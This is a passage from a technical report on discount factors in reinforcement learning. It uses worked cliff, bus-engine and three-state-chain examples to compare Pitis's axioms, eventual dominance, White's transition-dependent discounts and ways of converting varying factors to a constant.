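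These assumptions are reasonable for consumption, since we can imagine someone eating the same breakfast every day forever. Pitis objects that they are too strong for sequential decisions in general. A chess player can't move a pawn to e4 on every turn, so it makes no sense to ask how good the sequence e4, e4, e4, ... is. Similarly, in backgammon only the player who accepted the last double may offer the next one, so nobody can double twice in a row.

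Pitis also gives an example in which the amplifying step can follow itself. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. Each attempt to stay on the high path earns 25 and has a factor of 1.2, but half the time the agent trips and slides to the middle path, where its best plan is worth 80. The utility U of trying to stay high therefore satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

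The right-hand side is 73 + 0.6U, so U = 182.5. This is finite even though there is no limit to how good a lucky walk can be:

| Attempts, including the one that ends in a slide | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 121 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 170 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 229 |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1,144 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 7,734 |

Each further attempt halves the probability but eventually multiplies the utility by only about 1.2, so very long walks add almost nothing to the average utility. The probability that the agent stays up forever is zero. Pitis concludes that a trajectory with no finite utility is not a problem, because people rank prospects, and every prospect here has finite utility.

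I find this convincing for a fixed process, but it makes the permitted factors depend on the process. Suppose the cliff is less slippery and the agent trips only one time in ten. The equation becomes U = 25 + 1.2(0.9U + 0.1 × 80), and its only solution is −432.5. That can't be the expected utility, because every walk that ends in a slide is worth at least 121. The expected utility is infinite. On this cliff, a factor of 1.2 keeps the expected utility finite only if the agent trips more than one time in six. So someone who wants to state a goal once and use it in many environments has a practical reason to avoid factors above one.

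Bowling and colleagues have that aim, but they give no argument for their upper limit of one. It is part of their definition of a cumulative sum of rewards, which they take from Martha White. We can still work out what the limit assumes about preferences. Suppose A is better than B, a fair coin decides which of them the person gets, and the person chooses in advance which one the step t will precede. The two options are

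½(t·A) + ½B and ½(t·B) + ½A

The first has the higher utility if γ(t) is above one, and the second if it is below one. At exactly one, the person doesn't mind which continuation the step delays. To rule out values above one, Bowling and colleagues assume that nobody would prefer to put a step in front of the better continuation. This assumption fails in backgammon when the step doubles the stake, because a player would rather double before the better continuation than before the worse one.

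### Horizon continuity

An agent in a continuing task produces a trajectory with no end, and axioms about finite trajectories don't determine its utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define this utility as the limit of the utilities of the first T steps, and assume that the limit exists when they compare policies. The limit may not exist if every discount factor is one. For example, rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on give running totals that alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

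Pitis adds an axiom called horizon continuity. If an agent follows policy Π for n steps and then switches to any other policy Ω, the utility of this plan must approach the utility of following Π forever as n grows.

In the bus engine example with a constant factor of 0.9, let Π replace worn engines and let Ω never replace them. From high mileage, Ω is worth 2 and Π is worth 4.31. From low mileage, Ω is worth 3.45 and Π is worth 5.34. Switching from Π to Ω therefore lowers the value by at most 2.31 at the time of the switch. Discounted to the start, the loss is at most 0.9¹⁰ × 2.31, or about 0.81, for a switch after ten periods, and at most about 0.01 for a switch after fifty.

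Horizon continuity limits the product of the discount factors over time, so a single factor can exceed one. On the slippery cliff, a factor of 1.2 is allowed because the weight on staying high falls to 0.6 of its previous value at each step. A constant factor of one is also allowed in an episodic task, because nothing counts after the episode ends.

The axiom applies to every policy, including those nobody would want to follow. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* gives an example with one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and the risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. Always playing safe is worth 20. Taking the risk once and then playing safe is worth only −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, so the best policy never takes the risk.

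An agent that chooses partly at random will sometimes take the risky action anyway. The paper considers agents that also value having a choice, where a number β sets how strongly they favour better actions. If β is below about 0.38, the equation for the agent's value has no finite solution. At that threshold, the agent takes the risky action with probability ⅓, so its average discount factor is ⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 2 = 1. The horizon continuity axiom rules out this process because always taking the risky action doubles the weight of the future at every step. With finitely many states and a technical condition on the policies, the axiom guarantees a unique finite solution for every β.

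Pitis calls horizon continuity a mild form of impatience. It is mild for someone who already discounts, but it excludes anyone who cares only about the long-run average reward per step. The first n steps do not affect that average, so a plan that follows Π for n steps and then switches to Ω is worth as much as following Ω from the switch onward, however large n is. Its utility need not approach that of Π as n grows.

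Pitis's other axioms do allow such preferences, provided that the averages exist. Since the first step makes no difference, the formula holds with every reward equal to zero and every factor equal to one:

U(s, aΠ) = 0 + 1 × E[U(s′, Π)]

This equation is true, but its rewards can't be used to compare policies because they add up to zero for every policy. So the utility of an endless future equals the discounted sum of its rewards only if we assume something like horizon continuity.

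### Eventual dominance

Bowling and colleagues compare what two policies have produced after n steps, for every n, which avoids assigning a utility to an endless future. The first policy is at least as good as the second if its first n steps are at least as good as the second's for every n beyond some point. This report calls this rule eventual dominance.

Suppose the bus manager doesn't discount at all and starts with a worn engine. Replacing worn engines earns −0.5 in the first period, while never replacing them earns 0.2. After two periods the totals are 0.5 and 0.4, and after five the expected totals are about 1.81 and 1. Both totals grow without limit, but replacing stays ahead from the second period on, so it is the better policy.

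In this example, replacing also has the higher average reward, at 0.5 per period compared with 0.2. Bowling and colleagues prove that when the factors are all one, the policy with the higher average reward is always preferred. If policy A has a higher average than policy B, then after enough steps A's total reward divided by the number of steps stays above the midpoint between the two averages, which is 0.35 for the bus, and B's stays below it. From then on A's total is larger, so A is preferred.

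Eventual dominance can also rank policies with the same long-run average reward. If one policy earns 5 once and then 1 forever, and another earns 1 forever, both average 1, but the first policy's total is always 4 higher. Bowling and colleagues prove more generally that when two policies have the same average and both biases exist, the one with the higher bias is preferred. A policy's bias is the difference between its expected reward and its long-run average, summed over all steps.

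Eventual dominance leaves some policies unranked, even though the preferences over finite histories are complete. For example, one policy might earn nothing forever while another earns 1 and then alternately loses 2 and gains 2. Without discounting, the second policy's total alternates between 1 and −1, so neither policy stays ahead. Eventual dominance can also rank one policy above another when their discounted sums are equal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 now is worth as much as a reward of 0.1 at every step forever. But the second total is below 1 after any finite number of steps, so eventual dominance ranks the single reward strictly higher.

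Bowling and colleagues present their rule, eventual dominance, as one of several simple ways to handle endless futures, and mention Pitis's axiom, horizon continuity, as another. Eventual dominance is the better choice for someone who cares about long-run averages and can accept leaving some policies unranked. Horizon continuity suits someone who discounts and wants every policy to have a utility.

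### What the factor measures

Since γ(t) is a ratio of gaps, it measures how much is at stake after a transition relative to the same continuations on their own. The stakes can shrink because of impatience or because the task may end, as when the company sells a bus. They can also grow, as when a player accepts a double in backgammon, even though the players have not become more patient. Pitis therefore puts "discount" in quotation marks and also calls it an "anticipation function".

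Economists have more reason to speak of impatience. Kochov, following Epstein, interprets the discount factor as a local measure of impatience. Suppose someone consumes the same amount every period and has a factor of 0.8 at that level. To give up a little consumption now, they would want 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much next period. This interpretation requires a single good that can be consumed at a steady level, which a backgammon game doesn't have.

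Even for consumption, a varying discount factor can reflect something other than impatience. Kochov describes a person who will receive either a high or a low payment this period and chooses between two bets for the next. The first bet pays well if this period's payment is high, and the second pays well if it is low. If the two cases are equally likely, someone whose discount factor falls as consumption rises will tend to prefer the second bet, because next period's payment counts for more after a low one. Both bets pay out at the same time, so the preference reflects a desire to spread luck across periods rather than impatience, much like the manager's preference for solar over coal.

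Pitis points out that the discount factor also depends on how we divide time, for the same reason that annual interest rates are higher than monthly ones. If a factor of 0.81 per year expresses steady impatience, and we divide the year into two steps, each should have a factor of 0.9. Doubling a stake is a single event, so if we divide the step in which it happens, one half has a factor of 2 and the other a factor of 1. Small errors in the factor can also matter a great deal when it is close to one. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, raising a constant factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the discounted total from 100 to about 111.

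## What does a constant discount get wrong, and can better rewards repair it?

The axioms permit a discount factor that varies from one transition to the next, but a designer might hope to keep a constant factor and choose the rewards more carefully. Pitis tests this idea with the Cliff Example, which uses the three-path cliff from the last section, except that nobody trips. At each step the agent either stays on its path or drops to the path below, and it can never climb back up. The designer assigns these utilities:

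| Path | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low forever | 100 |
| Middle forever | 0 |
| High forever | 50 |
| Start in the middle, drop at once | 80 |
| Start in the middle, stay one step, then drop | 70 |
| Start high, drop twice at once | 70 |
| Start high, stay one step, then drop twice | 60 |

The best plan from anywhere is to reach the low path as soon as possible, and on either of the upper paths, a one-step delay lowers the plan's value by 10. An agent that will never drop is better off on the high path than on the middle one. These preferences don't look irrational.

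### Why no constant factor fits

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 everywhere. The utility of a path must then equal the reward for its first step plus 0.9 times the utility of the rest, and this determines all five rewards:

| Step | Equation | Reward R |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 100 = R + 0.9 × 100 | 10 |
| Drop from the middle | 80 = R + 0.9 × 100 | −10 |
| Stay in the middle | 70 = R + 0.9 × 80 | −2 |
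| Drop from high | 70 = R + 0.9 × 80 | −2 |
| Stay high | 60 = R + 0.9 × 70 | −3 |

These rewards also determine the values of the two paths not yet used. Staying high forever is worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30, and staying in the middle forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The correct utilities are 50 and 0, so both values are wrong and their order is reversed.

The same reversal happens with every constant factor γ below one. Staying in the middle must earn 70 − 80γ and staying high must earn 60 − 70γ, so staying in the middle earns 10(1 − γ) more per step. Over an endless walk, this discounted advantage sums to 10(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 10. At γ = 0.5, the high path gets its correct value of 50, but the middle path gets 60. At γ = 0.875, the middle path gets its correct value of 0, but the high path gets −10. At γ = 1, both steps earn −10, so the two paths tie.

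The utilities themselves show which factors are needed, because a factor is a ratio of gaps. Dropping at once from the high path is 20 better than never dropping. After one more step on the high path, the gap is only 60 − 50 = 10, so the factor for staying high is 0.5. In the middle, the same gap shrinks from 80 to 70, so the factor is 0.875. Pitis gives rewards and factors that reproduce all seven utilities:

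| Step | Reward | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |
| Drop from the middle | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| Drop from high | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying high forever is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying in the middle forever is worth 0. The three factors of 0.9 could take other values, because the seven utilities include only one continuation for each of those steps.

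A constant factor cannot match even the designer's ranking of the paths, let alone their exact values. Staying in the middle for two steps before dropping is worth 0.875 × 70 = 61.25, which is more than the 60 for staying high for one step before dropping twice. After the first step, the rest of each plan is worth 70, so with a constant factor the first plan can be better only if a step in the middle earns more than a step on the high path. Staying in the middle forever would then be better than staying high forever, but the designer prefers the opposite.

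### A constant discount that gets the best plan right

Pitis also offers a good defence of the constant factor. An agent that always follows the best plan never stays on the high or the middle path forever, so the wrong values for those two paths may not matter. Pitis proves that for every constant γ in [0, 1), exactly one reward function makes the values of optimal behaviour equal to the true utilities. Pitis calls the result the optimizing Markov decision process.

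Write U\*(s) for the utility of the best plan from state s, and U\*(s, a) for the utility of taking action a and following the best plan afterwards. The reward is

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γE[U\*(s′)]

The proof has three steps.

1. If a is the best action, U\*(s, a) equals U\*(s), and the definition becomes U\*(s) = R(s, a) + γE[U\*(s′)]. Applying this n times gives n discounted rewards plus γⁿ times an expected optimal utility. If the optimal utilities are bounded, the last term vanishes as n grows, so the discounted rewards of the best plan add up to its true utility.
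2. For any other action, R(s, a) + γE[U\*(s′)] is U\*(s, a), which cannot exceed U\*(s). No change of action therefore improves on the best plan, so it is also optimal in the new process.
3. Any reward that gives these values must satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution for R(s, a).

For the Cliff Example with γ = 0.9, the formula gives the rewards 10, −10, −2, −2 and −3 found above. An agent that maximizes their discounted sum drops to the low path as fast as it can, as the designer wants. With γ = 0, the reward for each step is the optimal utility of taking it (60 for staying high and 70 for dropping), so the agent doesn't need to look ahead.

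This result is useful because standard learning methods expect a single factor. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.99 and 0.995 as typical values in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. It also points out that when the aim is an undiscounted total, a factor below one limits errors in the agent's estimates and is not a property of the task. Pitis's theorem also lets the designer pick whichever constant makes learning easiest when a task's true factors vary, as long as the agent finds the best plan.

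The formula is hard to use because it requires the optimal utilities. To set the reward for staying high, the designer has to know that dropping at once is worth 70 and that dropping one step later is worth 60. In a large task, finding such numbers means solving the task first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that a designer who already knows the best plan could use a much cruder reward and give +1 for each action that follows the plan and −1 for any other. On the cliff with γ = 0.9, this reward gives both the high and the middle path a value of −10.

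People might be able to supply the missing information without solving the task themselves. The optimal advantage of an action is U\*(s, a) − U\*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for a mistake. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers people who compare pieces of behaviour by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best behaviour. If a researcher assumes that these people are adding up rewards, the function learned from their answers is really the optimal advantage, and the researcher then uses it as a reward. The optimizing process does much the same thing, since its reward can be written as

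R(s, a) = [U\*(s, a) − U\*(s)] + U\*(s) − γE[U\*(s′)]

The first bracket is the advantage. In the sum of discounted rewards, the remaining terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the optimal utility of the starting state. A policy's value is therefore that optimal utility minus the discounted loss from the policy's mistakes.

The cancellation works only if the agent uses the same factor the designer used to compute the rewards. Suppose an agent with a factor of 0.3 receives the cliff rewards computed for 0.9. For this agent, staying in the middle forever is worth −2/0.7, or about −2.9, and dropping to the low path is worth −10 + 0.3 × 10/0.7, or about −5.7, so it will never leave the middle. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves more generally, in an example environment, that for any reward and any two different factors,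 there is a second reward that ranks policies the same way as the first under one factor but not under the other.

### What happens when mistakes repeat

The optimizing process gets the cost of a single mistake right. Its errors appear when an agent makes several. The following table shows the value of staying on a path for some number of steps before dropping to the low path as fast as possible, with a constant factor of 0.9:

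| Steps before dropping | High: constant | High: true | Middle: constant | Middle: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 53.6 |
| 4 | 35.6 | 51.3 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 50.0 | 14.9 | 21.0 |
| Forever | −30 | 50 | −20 | 0 |

For delays of up to three steps, the middle path is better, and the constant factor ranks the two paths correctly. From four steps on, the high path is better, but the constant factor still values the middle path 10 higher. Each step of delay subtracts 10 on either path, measured at the time of the step. On the high path, the true weights on these losses are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so the total loss never exceeds 20. On the middle path, each weight is only an eighth smaller than the last, so the total can approach 80. With a constant factor of 0.9, the limit is 100 on both paths.

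Pitis's Theorem 7 gives the exact relation between the values and the utilities for any fixed policy π in a process with finitely many states:

u^π = u\* − (I − ΓT)⁻¹(I − γT)(v\* − v^π)

Here u^π and v^π are vectors of the policy's true utilities and its values in the optimizing process, with one entry per state. The corresponding vectors for the best plan, u\* and v\*, are equal. T contains the policy's transition probabilities, Γ contains the true discount factors for its actions, and I is the identity matrix. The difference v\* − v^π is the policy's shortfall in the optimizing process. Multiplying it by (I − γT) recovers the loss from the mistake at each step, and multiplying by (I − ΓT)⁻¹ adds these losses up again with the true factors. The inverse exists under horizon continuity and a technical condition on the range of available policies.

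An agent that stays on one path never changes state, so the matrices reduce to single numbers. For the high path, the shortfall is 70 − (−30) = 100. Multiplying by 1 − 0.9 gives a loss of 10 per step, and dividing that by 1 − 0.5 gives a true loss of 20, so the utility is 70 − 20 = 50. The middle path has the same shortfall and loss per step, but dividing by 1 − 0.875 gives a true loss of 80, so the utility is 80 − 80 = 0.

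The theorem implies that a policy with no shortfall in any state has no true loss, and it also limits the loss of an almost optimal policy. The utility lost through a mistake in a state is never larger than the shortfall there, so if no true discount factor exceeds 0.9, the true loss is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... = 10 times the largest shortfall. An agent that comes within 0.1 of the best value in every state is therefore within 1 of the best utility.

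But the theorem does not guarantee that a policy with a smaller shortfall has a smaller loss, and Pitis warns that preferences between imperfect policies may still be reversed. A large constant doesn't prevent such reversals. If γ is at least as large as every true factor, the optimizing process never overstates a policy's utility. A constant of 0.9 meets this condition on the cliff, but it understates the better endless walk by 80 and the worse one by only 20. If some true factor is above one, no permitted constant meets the condition.

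### Turning the factor into a chance of stopping

Another way to avoid a varying factor is to treat 1 − γ(t) as the probability that the episode ends after transition t, and add up the rewards without discounting. On the cliff, the walk would end with probability ½ after each step on the high path, ⅛ after each step in the middle, and ⅒ after any other step. An agent that tries to stay on the high path forever would then, on average, take two steps and earn 25 × 2 = 50. Unlike the optimizing process, this conversion gives every policy its correct utility.

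This repair changes the environment. In a simulator, the designer can end a run by drawing a random number. On a real cliff, the agent keeps going, so the designer has to draw the number and ignore whatever the agent does after the run is supposed to end. Random endings also add noise. The sure 50 for the high path becomes a gamble with a standard deviation of about 35. Fewer than one run in a thousand lasts beyond ten steps, so the agent gets very little experience of what happens later.

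Converting discount factors into stopping probabilities also mixes the task with the environment. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) keeps the two separate so that several tasks can share one environment. In White's example, one agent in an office has to reach the kitchen and another the conference room. If the designer converted each task's discount factors, the same corridor would need two sets of transition probabilities.

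The simple conversion fails for factors above one because it would need a negative probability of stopping. *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (Feinberg and Huang, 2015) describes a more powerful conversion that often works, based on an idea that Arthur Veinott credited to Alan Hoffman. It gives each state s a positive weight μ(s), divides the rewards earned in s by μ(s), and multiplies the discounted probability of moving from s to s′ by μ(s′)/μ(s). With suitable weights, these products can serve as the transition probabilities of a process with a constant factor below one. If the probabilities out of a state sum to less than one, the remainder becomes the probability of stopping there.

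Take the slippery cliff from the last section, where staying high has a factor of 1.2, the agent slides half the time, and always trying to stay high is worth 182.5. Give the high path a weight of 2 and the other paths a weight of 1, and use a constant factor of 0.9. The reward for trying to stay high falls from 25 to 12.5. The new probability of staying high is 1.2 × ½/0.9 = ⅔, and the new probability of sliding is half of that, or ⅓. The value V of always trying to stay high satisfies

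V = 12.5 + 0.9(⅔V + ⅓ × 80)

so V = 91.25, which is exactly half of 182.5. Feinberg and Huang prove that every policy that depends only on the current state keeps its value, apart from the known weight of the starting state. The ranking of such policies from any one state is therefore correct, even among bad ones.

This conversion works only if the future's total weight stays finite under every policy, so it fails on the less slippery cliff, where the agent slips a tenth of the time. When it works, it is an excellent way to compute utilities, but it describes a cliff on which the agent slips a third of the time, rather than the actual half. A designer can use the altered probabilities in a planning program, but an agent that learns by walking on the real cliff will experience the real ones.

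### Paying rewards that are already discounted

The environment can stay as it is if the designer discounts each reward before giving it to the agent. The designer multiplies each reward by the product of all the discount factors so far, and the agent adds up what it receives. Bowling and colleagues use this approach for goals that belong to a designer and not to the agent. They choose it because the agent then receives a single number at each step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, though they mention that the designer could also send the reward and the discount factor separately.

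An agent that stays on the high path would receive 25, then 12.5, then 6.25 and so on, for a total of 50. Every path gets its correct utility, and factors above one cause no special difficulty. However, the reward for the same step now depends on what came before it. Computing that reward requires remembering the running product of the factors, which cannot be determined from the current path. This is still much less to remember than the complete history, which a reward equal to the change in utility may require.

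An agent that ignores the product can rank actions wrongly. Suppose one run starts in the middle, and the agent stays for one step and then drops, collecting 70. Another run starts high, and the agent stays for one step and then drops to the middle, so the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. When it then drops to the low path, it collects 0.45 × 80 = 36 from there on. The agent would conclude from these two runs that staying in the middle (70) is better than dropping (36), although dropping from the middle is always better by 10.

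Adding the running product to the state removes this confusion. The reward then depends only on the state and the action, and the agent can use a constant discount factor of one. But the cliff example grows from three states to infinitely many, because every extra step on the high path halves the product again. The best action does not depend on the product, though an ordinary learning program would have to discover this. The payments also become too small to learn from. After ten steps on the high path, they are less than a thousandth of their original size.

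### When the choice of form matters

The constant factor is harmless when the agent reliably finds the best plan in the environment for which the designer computed the rewards, but it can cause serious harm if that environment changes. Suppose a rockfall blocks the way from the middle path to the low one. With Pitis's varying factors, an agent on the high path can stay there, which is worth 50, or drop to the middle path and remain there, which is worth −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2. With the rewards computed before the rockfall and a constant factor of 0.9, staying is worth −30 and dropping at once is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so the agent drops and cannot come back.

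The old reward for staying high was −3 because the agent could do better by going down to the low path, a move that is no longer possible. To repair the optimizing process, the designer has to work out the new optimal utilities, then raise the reward for staying high to 5 and the reward for staying in the middle from −2 to 0. In the version with varying discount factors, the rewards and discount factors can all stay the same.

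The choice also matters when a designer compares imperfect agents. Suppose agent A never leaves the high path. Agent B drops to the middle path at once, then has a one-in-ten chance at each step of dropping to the low path.

| | Constant factor of 0.9 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: stays high | −30 | 50 |
| B: drops, then hesitates | 27.4 | 31.9 |

Both agents start in the same place, so this is an ordinary choice between two policies. A designer using the constant factor would replace A with B and record a large improvement, even though the true utility would fall by 18. Training could do the same if it moved gradually from A's behaviour towards B's and stopped there. B is a step towards the best plan, so the change would be worthwhile if the agent later learned not to hesitate. Pitis doubts that we can generally count on this, because human preferences may be so complex that no agent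 ever finds the best plan.

It is therefore safer to specify the goal with its varying factors and convert it only when an algorithm needs a constant. From the rewards and factors, a designer can compute the optimizing process, the stopping probabilities or the discounted payments. A designer can't recover the original rewards and factors from the optimizing process alone. On the cliff, its rewards would be the same if the true factors for staying high and staying in the middle were both 0.9.

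## How does one discount function cover episodes, continuing tasks and options?

Researchers usually use different algorithms and proofs for episodic and continuing tasks, and a separate set of terms for options. An option is a policy with rules for where it may start and when it stops, so that an agent can use it like one long action. White showed that a transition-dependent discount function can describe all three without changing the environment.

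### The environment first, then the task

White starts with an environment that consists only of states, actions and transition probabilities. A task then adds four things:

- a set of policies to evaluate or choose from
- a reward r(s, a, s′) for each transition
- a discount γ(s, a, s′) between zero and one for each transition
- an interest i(s), which is zero or more, for each state

The interest function sets how much accuracy matters in each state when a learning program can only approximate the values. It doesn't affect the states' true values.

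Write R₁, R₂, R₃ for the rewards of successive transitions and γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ for their discounts. The return is

G = R₁ + γ₁R₂ + γ₁γ₂R₃ + γ₁γ₂γ₃R₄ + …

The same sum followed from memorylessness. Bowling and colleagues adopted White's discount function because it let them write the average-reward, discounted and episodic objectives as one formula.

### A chain with three states

White's main example has three states in a row, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and two actions, left and right. Every step gives a reward of −1. Going right from s₃ completes the task and takes the agent back to s₁. To get definite numbers, suppose going left from s₁ leaves the agent there, and the agent goes right three times out of four.

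The textbook approach adds a repeating final state, called an absorbing state, after s₃. This gives the correct return, but a real agent has to begin another episode, so the program must move it from the absorbing state to s₁ by a jump that is not part of the model.

White instead sets γ(s₃, right, s₁) = 0 and leaves every other discount at one. The agent goes from s₃ to s₁ by an ordinary transition, and nothing after that transition counts towards the finished episode. The values satisfy

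V(s₁) = −1 + ¾V(s₂) + ¼V(s₁)

V(s₂) = −1 + ¾V(s₃) + ¼V(s₁)

V(s₃) = −1 + ¾ × 0 × V(s₁) + ¼V(s₂)

The solution is about −5.04, −3.70 and −1.93, the same as with the absorbing state.

Setting every discount to 0.9 turns the chain into a continuing task. The agent then loses 1 at every step whatever it does, so every policy is worth −10 and the agent has no reason to go right. In the episodic version, the agent has a reason to finish quickly only because one discount is zero.

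Before White, several researchers had let the discount depend only on the state the agent enters. In the chain, this means putting the zero on either s₃ or s₁, and both choices give wrong values:

| | Right from s₃ | Right from s₂ | Left from s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1 | −2.93 | −6.04 |
| Zero on entering s₃ | −4.11 | −1 | −4.11 |
| Zero on entering s₁ | −1 | −2.54 | −1 |

If the zero is on s₃, the count stops one step too early, and the last step of the episode runs on into the next episode. If the zero is on s₁, retreating from s₂ looks as good as finishing. An agent that maximized its return under this discount would turn back at s₂, and an agent at s₁ would stay there forever. White saw a similar failure in a simulated taxi that picked up its passenger but never delivered them.

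Setting the discount to zero at the state the agent leaves doesn't work either, since going left from s₃ would also end the episode. Pitis's state-action discount works here because going right from s₃ always leads to s₁. But if that step sometimes failed and kept the agent in s₃, the designer would want a zero only when it succeeded, so the discount would have to depend on the next state. Pitis's axioms allow this only if finishing counts as a different outcome from being in s₁, which brings back the extra state that White wanted to avoid.

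### What a zero does during learning

In temporal-difference learning, a program keeps an estimate of each state's value. After each transition, it moves the estimate for the old state towards the target r + γ(t)V(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state.

Suppose the estimates for s₁, s₂ and s₃ are −5, −4 and −2, and the agent goes right from s₃. The target is −1 + 0 × (−5) = −1, which is 1 higher than the estimate for s₃. If the discount were one, the target would be −6, and the negative rewards of the next episode would lower the estimate for s₃.

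Many programs also use each error to correct the estimates for states the agent visited earlier. They keep a weight for each state, called an eligibility trace. At every step, the program multiplies all the weights by γ(t)λ, where λ is a number from zero to one, and then adds one to the weight of the current state. With λ = 0.5, an agent that has gone straight from s₁ to s₃ has weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With a step size of 0.1, the error of 1 raises the estimates for s₁, s₂ and s₃ by 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1.

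The discount of zero then sets all three weights to zero, and the agent's arrival in s₁ gives that state a new weight of one. The next error changes only the estimate for s₁, so the new episode can't affect what the program learned from the old one. White points out that programs for episodic tasks usually need a separate instruction to clear the trace, which is easy to get wrong. Here the same code runs in episodic and continuing tasks, and White's convergence proofs cover both.

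The common format also makes experiments easier to compare, because researchers can measure learning in steps for every task. When they count episodes instead, they often cap the length of each episode. White notes that a low cap can penalize an algorithm that is slow to reach the goal in its first few episodes but then learns quickly.

### The cost of using states alone

A state-dependent discount can express everything that a transition-dependent one can if we add states. White's construction adds an intermediate state for every combination of s, a and s′. The agent passes through this state on the way from s to s′, and the transition's discount applies when the agent enters it. With n states and |A| actions, the new process can have up to |A|n² + n states.

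For the three-state chain, this gives 2 × 9 + 3 = 21 states. Four would be enough, since only the step from s₃ to s₁ needs an intermediate state. But an environment with 100 states, four actions and a different discount for every transition could need 40,100 states.

White proves that the original states keep their values. The agent also divides its time among them in the same proportions as before, not counting the half of its steps spent in intermediate states. The equivalence holds for programs that estimate values from features of the state, provided that each intermediate state has the same features as the state after it. Otherwise the program uses some of its limited capacity on the intermediate states, which may make its estimates for the original states worse.

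A designer can save space by adding intermediate states only where a task's discount requires them. But two tasks in the same environment may then have different states, which makes it harder to share features and code between them. The case for transition-dependent discounts therefore rests on convenience rather than on what they can express, but it is still strong because the inconvenience grows with each added task.

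White also considers random discounts and shows that the values depend only on their average. If a transition's discount is zero with probability 0.3 and one otherwise, we can replace it with a fixed discount of 0.7.

### Average reward

White describes a common view that discounting is useful for prediction, but that policies should be chosen by their average reward per step. The argument for this view uses an identity that holds for constant discounts.

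Let d(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s in the long run, known as the stationary distribution. Take the Bellman equation for each state, multiply it by d(s), and add the results:

Σ d(s)V(s) = Σ d(s)r(s) + γ Σ d(s)V(s)

The last sum contains d(s) again because an agent that starts in a state drawn from the stationary distribution is still distributed that way after one step. Rearranging gives

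Σ d(s)V(s) = (average reward) / (1 − γ)

In the bus engine example, the policy of replacing worn engines spends two thirds of its time at low mileage and one third at high mileage, so its average reward is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−0.5) = 0.5. At a discount of 0.9, its value is 5.34 at low mileage and 4.31 at high mileage. The average of these values, weighted by the time spent in each state, is 5, which equals the average reward divided by one minus the discount, 0.5/(1 − 0.9).

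If we judge policies by this weighted average, a constant discount changes the scale but not the ranking. The discount still matters to a manager who already has a bus. At a discount of 0.5, as before, the manager does best never to replace the engine, but the weighted average is 0.4 for never replacing and 1 for replacing. The average ranks the policies differently because a manager who never replaces the engine ends up with a worn one for good, so that policy's average includes only the value at high mileage.

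When the discount varies, we can't factor it out of the sum, and the identity fails. Suppose the discount is 0.98 for keeping a worn engine and 0.9 for every other step. Never replacing the engine now has a weighted average value of 0.2/0.02 = 10, while replacing it still has a value of 5. Never replacing therefore has the higher value, although it earns only 0.2 per period against 0.5. White concludes that the argument for average reward doesn't extend to transition-dependent discounts, which can change the best policy.

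### Options as tasks

State-dependent discounting is an older idea than options. *TD Models* (Sutton, 1995) developed models that predict the future at a mixture of time scales for an agent whose behaviour is fixed. *Multi-time Models for Temporally Abstract Planning* (Precup and Sutton) extended them to agents that choose what to do. The standard definition of an option comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). An option has three parts: an initiation set I of states where it may start, a policy π, and a termination function β, where β(s) is the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in s.

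In an option for opening a door, for example, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option stops once the door is open, and it may start only where there is a door. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

The models of 1995 had also used the letter β, but with the opposite meaning. There it was the part that continues, so it worked like a discount. White in effect goes back to this reading and treats an option as a task with the discount

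γ(s, a, s′) = 1 − β(s′)

The rewards stay the same, and the interest is one inside the initiation set and zero outside it. White admits that the proof is mostly a matter of definitions. However, the translation is more general than the original, because stopping can depend on the whole transition and the interest can take any nonnegative value.

A task defined this way counts only the rewards that the agent collects while the option runs. To make an agent learn to reach a particular state, Sutton and colleagues add a value g(s) for stopping in state s. For example, in an environment of four rooms, an option for reaching one hallway has a stopping value of 1 in that hallway and 0 in every other state outside the room. We can include the stopping value in White's form by adding γg(s′) to the reward for the last step, where γ is the ordinary discount, so a reward and a discount for each transition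 are still enough to define the task.

### How steps combine

A transition with reward r and discount γ turns the utility u of whatever follows into r + γu. If a transition (r₁, γ₁) comes before a transition (r₂, γ₂), the total is

r₁ + γ₁(r₂ + γ₂u) = (r₁ + γ₁r₂) + γ₁γ₂u

The two transitions together therefore act like a single transition with reward r₁ + γ₁r₂ and discount γ₁γ₂. On Pitis's cliff, staying on the high path for a step has reward 25 and discount 0.5, and dropping to the middle has reward −2 and discount 0.9. Together they have reward 25 + 0.5 × (−2) = 24 and discount 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The best plan from the middle path is worth 80, so the whole plan is worth 24 + 0.45 × 80 = 60, as the designer specified.

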